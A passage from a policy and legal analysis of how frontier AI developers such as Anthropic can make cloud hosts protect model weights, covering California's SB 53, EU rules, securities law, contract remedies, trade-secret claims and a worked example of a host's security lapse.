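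The state laws may not last in their current form. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that does so.

### Misleading statements

SB 53 also restricts what a developer can say about its security. It forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about a large developer's compliance with its framework, or about any frontier developer's "management of catastrophic risk". The second phrase isn't limited to the designated framework, so it could apply to statements in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or in an executive's forum post. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

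General consumer law is poorly suited to enforcing these promises. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, including about security, but only if the deceptive claim would matter to customers' choices. A business that uses Claude to write software may not care whether someone steals the model's weights, because the theft would mostly endanger the public and the financial loss would fall mostly on Anthropic.

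Investors have much more reason to care, because a developer's weights are among its most valuable assets. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that would matter to them. Investors suing for fraud generally have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. But a company can be liable for a material error in the documents used to sell shares in a public offering even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. Investors can sue under these laws themselves, whereas only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a misleading statement under SB 53.

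A company's legal exposure depends partly on how it words a claim. Anthropic's statement in its Roadmap that it "hopes and expects" its protections to remain sufficient would be hard to prove false. Its May 2025 statement that partners "must implement equivalent security controls" is a claim about an existing requirement. If a similar claim appeared in its offering documents and a major host were not bound by such a requirement, investors would have a much stronger case. There is no public evidence that the 2025 statement was untrue.

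Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made another factual claim shortly after the listing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January, partly for "time to improve the security guarding its model weights". He added that the delay was not due to any security incident or credible concern about one. If Anthropic had known of a serious breach at a host, that last statement could have misled investors even though it doesn't mention hosts.

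SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a fall in share value from property damage. The law also leaves remedies under other laws intact, so investors could still sue over the same event.

### Who would be liable for Northgate's lapse

Suppose Larkspur has annual revenue of $10 billion, is publicly traded and has signed the EU Code. Its framework under SB 53 says that two people must approve all access to its weights, including at hosts. Northgate, which has never trained a model, lets one technician work alone. The technician copies the weights and sells them to a criminal group.

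Northgate isn't liable under California's SB 53 because it isn't a frontier developer. Larkspur has failed to comply with its own framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If it had also published, without checking, a statement that every host was following the rule, the Attorney General could seek another $1 million. The total would be 0.02% of Larkspur's revenue.

The result would change if Northgate had shown Larkspur a false audit report. Larkspur's public statement might then have been reasonable and in good faith, which would remove the second penalty. If Larkspur's framework had promised only to *require* two approvals from its hosts, and its contract had done so, Larkspur might have complied fully. No company would then be liable under SB 53 for the theft.

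In the EU, Larkspur would have to report the theft within five days of learning about it. The Commission could ask whether Larkspur's security at Northgate was adequate and, if it wasn't, fine Larkspur up to 3% of turnover, or $300 million, which is 150 times the two Californian penalties combined. A false audit report from Northgate might count in Larkspur's favour, but Larkspur would still have the duty to secure the model. Northgate might separately be in breach of the EU's NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law that covers cloud providers but is not specific to model weights.

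From January 2027, the result in New York would be much like California's, but the maximum penalty would be higher if Larkspur had broken the law before. Investors could sue Larkspur if it had misled them about its hosts, but they couldn't win just by showing that a theft had happened and the share price had fallen.

Larkspur could try to recover some of these costs from Northgate, but only under their contract or general law. None of the three AI laws gives a developer a claim against its host.

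### Proposals to regulate hosts directly

OpenAI's October 2026 proposal to impose security duties on companies that host models would fill this gap most directly, because a regulator could act against Northgate without first finding Larkspur at fault.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have regulated hosts to protect the public from dangerous tenants, but it wouldn't have protected a tenant's weights from the host's staff. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators of computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were and be able to shut down any resources used to train an advanced model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

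In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the industry's overall pace. None of the five is specifically about cloud hosts. According to Stanton, Amodei raises weight security when discussing competition with China, calling for "strong security to protect model weights" and for blocks on China's remote access to data centres. A ban on remote access would presumably require hosts to turn some customers away, which is closer to SB 1047 than to a duty to protect Claude.

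Other parts of the plan could reach hosts indirectly. It would let the government block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, perhaps including one through an insecure host. Amodei also wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. At a company that runs its own data centres, that access might include the machines that hold the weights. On Bedrock, an evaluator with the same access as Anthropic's employees apparently couldn't enter the account that holds Claude.

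## What a developer could do if a larger host fell short

A developer has no claim against its host under the AI laws, so its leverage comes from their contract, general law, and how much each company needs the other. Anthropic disclosed many financial terms of its hosting contracts in October 2026, while preparing to go public, but the security terms are still private.

### What Anthropic's filings disclose

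An American company must file a registration statement before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates from 26 October. By 2 November Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). An amendment to the statement on 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

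Cloud hosts will receive only part of this money, because the total also includes chip leases. Some of the money may never fall due. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the earlier figure.

Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) lists minimum payments that Anthropic owes its three main hosts even if it leaves the machines idle. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) describes a looser arrangement with SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that rents Nvidia-based capacity to Anthropic.

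| Host | Anthropic's spending | Period | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft commits a material breach and doesn't fix it; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
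| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Whether weak protection of Claude's weights would be a "material breach" depends on contracts that aren't public. In general American contract law, a breach is material if it deprives the other side of a substantial part of what it bargained for. Letting thieves copy the weights might well meet that test, but letting one technician work alone for a month, with no theft, might not, unless the contract specifically allowed the developer to leave for that reason.

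*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits, and the hosting contracts aren't among them. Anthropic filed financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, along with office leases and a chip lease, and blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. US securities rules let a company omit terms that it treats as confidential and that aren't material to investors.

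Outsiders therefore don't know what security Amazon, Google or Microsoft owes Anthropic, how fast they must report a theft, whether Anthropic can inspect their data centres, how long they have to repair a fault, or what they would pay if they failed. The prospectus doesn't even list all of Anthropic's suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared it with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

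Even less is public about OpenAI, which has made no such filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's computing contracts.

### Standard cloud terms

A developer that didn't negotiate would get the terms that clouds offer ordinary customers. In its standard customer agreement, AWS promises reasonable and appropriate measures to help customers secure their content. It limits its liability to what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months, and it excludes liability for lost profits. Google and Microsoft use similar limits. Microsoft's limit doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality unless they concern customers' data, which would probably include a file of weights.

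A liability cap of one year's fees is high for a very large customer. Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon, spread evenly, is about $11 billion a year. The exclusion of lost profits would hurt Anthropic more than the cap would, because most of its loss from a stolen model would be lost business.

The standard terms also give customers weak inspection and notice rights. Under AWS's data protection terms, customers normally exercise their audit rights by reading reports from auditors that AWS hires. AWS promises to report security incidents without undue delay, but only for personal data, and model weights aren't personal data in any ordinary sense.

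Anthropic has almost certainly negotiated better terms than these. The usual roles are also partly reversed on Bedrock, where Amazon runs copies of a model that Anthropic supplies. A licence would normally limit what Amazon may do with those copies, and it may matter more for the weights than any agreement under which Anthropic rents machines.

### Demanding repairs and inspecting them

The mildest remedy is a formal notice that gives the host a fixed time to fix the fault. To use it, the developer needs the host to have broken a specific contract term, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. Sending a notice takes little effort, but the weights stay exposed until the host fixes the fault.

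A right to cure a breach also suits some breaches better than others. A customer that pays late can cure the breach by paying, but a host that has already lost the weights can fix the security flaw the thief used, and perhaps satisfy the contract, without undoing any of the harm. A developer would therefore want the right to suspend the service immediately after certain failures, and to treat an actual theft as a breach that the host can't cure.

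An audit could find the fault before anyone uses it to steal the weights. The developer needs a right to see access logs and enter the data centre, or to send an auditor it trusts. Hosts can fairly object that other customers' systems are in the same building and that letting in an inspector adds a security risk. A sensible compromise would be an independent auditor who reports only on the controls that protect the weights. OpenAI already asks for both logs and site reviews in its standard supplier terms.

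Audits cost money and take staff time. They can also reveal a serious weakness at a host, after which Anthropic can't in good faith keep telling investors or regulators that all its hosts are secure.

### Holding back models and removing weights

A developer can refuse to put its next model on a host's machines unless its contract promises the host every new release. OpenAI has less freedom to do this than Anthropic because of its Azure-first terms and Microsoft's licence to its models.

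Anthropic already does something like this with the Fable and Mythos models, which Microsoft sells but doesn't host. No public evidence shows that security was the reason, and the arrangement could equally reflect where Anthropic had suitable chips. But it shows that a developer can keep a host as a sales channel without giving it the weights, although the developer then has to find the computing power elsewhere.

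Holding back a new model doesn't protect older ones already on the host's machines. To protect those, the developer has to withdraw their weights from the region with the fault. It needs a right to demand deletion, including of backups, and some proof that the host has complied. On Bedrock, Anthropic would depend on Amazon for both. It would also need permission to serve the affected customers from another region, but some customers couldn't accept that because their own rules require data to stay in one country.

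### Ending the contract

To leave Google, Amazon or Microsoft early over security, Anthropic would have to prove a material breach and then wait to see whether the host repaired it. If Anthropic stopped paying and a judge or arbitrator later decided that the breach wasn't material, Anthropic would itself be in breach and could owe much of the remaining minimum spend.

The SpaceXAI contracts avoid this problem. After the initial periods, Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice without proving that SpaceXAI did anything wrong. But SpaceXAI can leave on the same terms, which makes Anthropic's supply less secure.

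A developer that left a host would also lose customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion. Some of those customers would follow Claude to another cloud. Anthropic contracts with them directly and pays the host a fee, according to its prospectus, quoted in Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). The direct contracts should make moving them easier. But many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). An interruption might persuade them to try a rival.

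Anthropic's financing could suffer too. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Anthropic might miss those targets if it withdrew from Amazon's data centres. Zinner also describes Amazon's right, when $6.2 billion of older loans fall due, to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements. That right is unrelated to security, but a developer could ask for a similar right to withhold rent until the host repairs a fault, which would be much easier to use than the right to leave.

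### Damages and trade secrets

To win damages, the developer must prove that the host broke the contract and that this caused a loss of a particular size. The size is the hardest to prove. If a competitor's next model is suddenly better, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from stolen weights. Damages also compensate only the developer. If a criminal group used the model to attack hospitals, Larkspur could not claim the hospitals' losses under the contract unless it had to pay for them.

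The developer and its host could agree in advance on a sum the host would owe for a breach. American courts generally enforce such terms if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. Anthropic has already signed one contract in which a breach changes the interest rate. The notes it issues to Broadcom in place of rent normally carry 9% interest, but carry 13% if issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". A hosting contract could similarly cut the developer's rent for every week that a required control is missing.

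A developer could bring a trade-secret claim whether or not its contract has a security clause. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue anyone who acquires its secret by improper means, or who uses it knowing that someone else acquired it that way. A court can forbid further use, award damages, and add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary cases, it can order the stolen copy seized before the thief hears about the lawsuit.

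In the Northgate case, Larkspur could sue the technician and the buyers. A claim against Northgate would be much harder, because carelessly letting someone steal a secret isn't the same as stealing it. Northgate might be liable for what its employee did at work, but it would argue that the technician was acting against its interests and for private gain. If Northgate's executives had ordered the theft, as in Habryka's scenario, Northgate itself would have stolen the secret and the Act would apply directly.

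The Act also protects only owners who took "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. If a developer sent its weights to a host without any security or confidentiality terms, the defendant could argue that the developer hadn't taken such measures. So a developer has a legal reason to impose these terms on its host even if its safety framework doesn't require them. However, a judgment can't recover weights that somebody has posted online, and it may be worthless against a buyer in a country that doesn't enforce American judgments.

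### A failure in one region

Suppose Larkspur earns $10 billion a year and Northgate carries 40% of its traffic, worth $4 billion. Larkspur's contract requires two people to approve any access to the weights. Larkspur discovers that Northgate has ignored this rule in one region, which carries 10% of Larkspur's traffic. Northgate says the repair will take two months.

Larkspur's other hosts have spare room for 6% of its total traffic. Larkspur owes Northgate at least $2 billion a year for the next five years. It also has a new model ready, and expects the model to raise sales by 20% wherever it is available.

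| Larkspur's response | Sales lost | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Send a notice and wait two months | None | Exposed for two months |
| Keep the new model off Northgate for two months | $133 million | New model safe, older ones still exposed |
| Withdraw all weights from the region for two months | $67 million | Safe from the fault, if Northgate deletes every copy |
| Leave Northgate and take a year to replace it | $3.4 billion | Safe from Northgate, if it deletes every copy |

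The region brings in $1 billion a year, or $167 million in two months. Larkspur can move 60% of the region's traffic elsewhere, so it loses 40% of that revenue, or $67 million. Larkspur owes the minimum payment even if it leaves the machines empty, so withdrawing neither adds to its rent nor reduces it.

If a theft would cost Larkspur $5 billion, withdrawing from the region is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of theft during those two months by more than 1.3 percentage points ($67 million divided by $5 billion). Leaving Northgate altogether would have to reduce the chance by 68 points to be worthwhile, and could cost another $10 billion if a court decided that a fault in one region wasn't a material breach. Larkspur could therefore credibly threaten to withdraw from the region, but hardly to leave Northgate.

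If a tenth of the region's business never returned, Larkspur would lose another $100 million a year, which would raise the threshold to about 3.3 points after one year. Counting harm to the public would lower the threshold. If a theft would also do $20 billion of damage to other people and Larkspur counted it, even a 0.3-point reduction would justify the $67 million. Larkspur has no financial reason to count most of that damage, which is part of the case for regulation.

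Northgate should agree to the repair if it expects Larkspur to carry out its threat. If Northgate keeps 20% of sales as a fee, for example, the region earns it about $17 million a month, so a $15 million repair would pay for itself within a month. Northgate is larger than Larkspur, but its size matters less here than the region's earnings. The minimum payment weakens the threat, though, because Northgate would still collect rent on the idle machines.

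### How much each side needs the other

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with computing power, sell Claude to their own customers, own part of Anthropic and develop competing models. A developer that complains to such a host about its security is therefore also complaining to an investor and distributor, whose goodwill it may need for something else at the same time.

An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thought Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". Another thought Amazon, which is losing the race to build the best models, wouldn't suffer much if the leader stumbled.

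However, Amazon's investment gives it some incentive to protect Anthropic from theft. In April its stake was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to another article in Fortune (2026), at a much lower valuation than Anthropic later reached. Any theft that damaged Anthropic would also reduce the value of that stake. The incentive is only partial, because Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12% of the company, unless it waives the limit, and Google no more than 14.99%. An owner of 12% bears only about $12 billion of a $100 billion fall in value. The hosts' shares also generally carry no vote, so Amazon can't use them to outvote Anthropic's management in a dispute about security.

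The hosts depend on their tenants for future revenue as well. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19% of the $578 billion in future business that AWS had under contract at the end of September, by Sean's calculation. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in computing contracts that AIStockWire tracks. A host that lost either company over security would find few customers of that size to replace it. But a contract that the tenant can't easily cancel secures most of that revenue in advance, so Anthropic probably had the most leverage just before it signed. The Responsible Scaling Officer's review of contracts would have been most useful then.

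Using several hosts helps more than any single contract clause. Anthropic describes its computing power as one interchangeable pool across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it can move work away from a host it distrusts. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* agreed that this gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller company, but warned that contracted capacity may still lack power and permits. Anthropic also can't move much work if the machines at its other hosts are all busy.

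A host also has its reputation to protect, because a cloud that let Claude's weights be stolen would struggle to win other developers' business. But a theft harms the host's reputation only if it becomes public, and the developer may prefer to keep it quiet because the news would hurt its own share price and embarrass it in front of customers.

### Microsoft's test in India

The clearest known case of a host bypassing a safety procedure it had agreed with a developer involves GPT-4. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

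This wasn't a theft, since Microsoft had legitimate access to the model, and the missing approval concerned a product release, not the security of the model's weights. But Microsoft ignored an agreed procedure, and OpenAI apparently had no technical means of stopping the test. OpenAI announced no penalty. In January 2023 the two companies extended their partnership with a new multibillion-dollar investment by Microsoft, and Bing's GPT-4 chatbot launched the following month. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power at the time, so it would have been surprising for OpenAI to cut Microsoft off.

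### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A developer would find it hard to do this alone, but the episode shows that a developer can take a leading model off the market at short notice and restore it 19 days later without destroying its business.

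This is weaker evidence about withdrawing weights from a host. The dates don't show how long each cloud took to comply, or whether any of them deleted its copies. A cloud can stop sales by switching off customer access, but a technician could still steal any weights left on its servers. The quick return makes it plausible that at least some copies stayed where they were. A government order also gives both companies a legal excuse for not performing their contract, whereas a developer acting alone would have to defend its decision.

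The episode also shows that a host can influence a developer's fortunes outside their contract. The Information's *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had voiced worries about one of Anthropic's models before the government acted. He may have been sincere, and a host that sees a danger in a model should probably raise it. But a developer in a dispute with Amazon about data centres would have to consider that Amazon could raise concerns about the developer's models.

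### The safeguards of September 2026

Anthropic got further by cooperating with its hosts. At the start of September 2026 it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it is developing with its customers and intends to offer through all three large clouds. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining customers' data.

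This is evidence that Anthropic can get hosts to support a common safety measure, but the measure concerns what customers do with Claude and doesn't protect its weights. It also helps hosts sell Claude, because many businesses want their data deleted and a host that supports the safeguards can offer them those terms. A rule that two engineers must be present whenever someone services a server would cost the host money and attract few customers, so Anthropic would probably have to pay for it or insist on it.

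### Industries where duties must flow down

American defence contractors don't have to rely on bargaining power in the same way. Under a standard Defense Department contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, a contractor that handles certain sensitive information must protect it, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and include the same clause in its contracts with subcontractors who handle the information. If the contractor stores the information with an outside cloud provider, it must "require and ensure" that the provider meets a specified government security standard and follows the rules on reporting incidents and preserving evidence.

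The word "ensure" means the contractor can't satisfy the clause just by signing a contract with the cloud provider. A contractor that knowingly makes false claims about its compliance also risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf.

European banks have an even closer equivalent. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract with a cloud provider must cover security, the location of data, help with incidents and the bank's rights to end the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank and its regulator rights to enter, inspect and audit, and provide a transition period for the bank to move its systems elsewhere. The bank can use independent auditors or share an audit with other customers,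 which partly answers the hosts' objection to having many inspectors.

The EU also supervises the largest suppliers directly. In November 2025 European regulators named 19 companies as critical to the financial sector, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The regulators can inspect these companies and fine them for refusing to cooperate.

Because the law makes all European banks ask for inspection rights, a large cloud can't refuse them without giving up that market, though it might refuse a single bank that asked alone. There are far fewer developers of frontier models, and no law makes them all ask for the same terms. Amazon therefore has to accept inspections if it wants to run even a small European bank's critical systems, but Anthropic has to negotiate for the right to inspect the machines that hold Claude.
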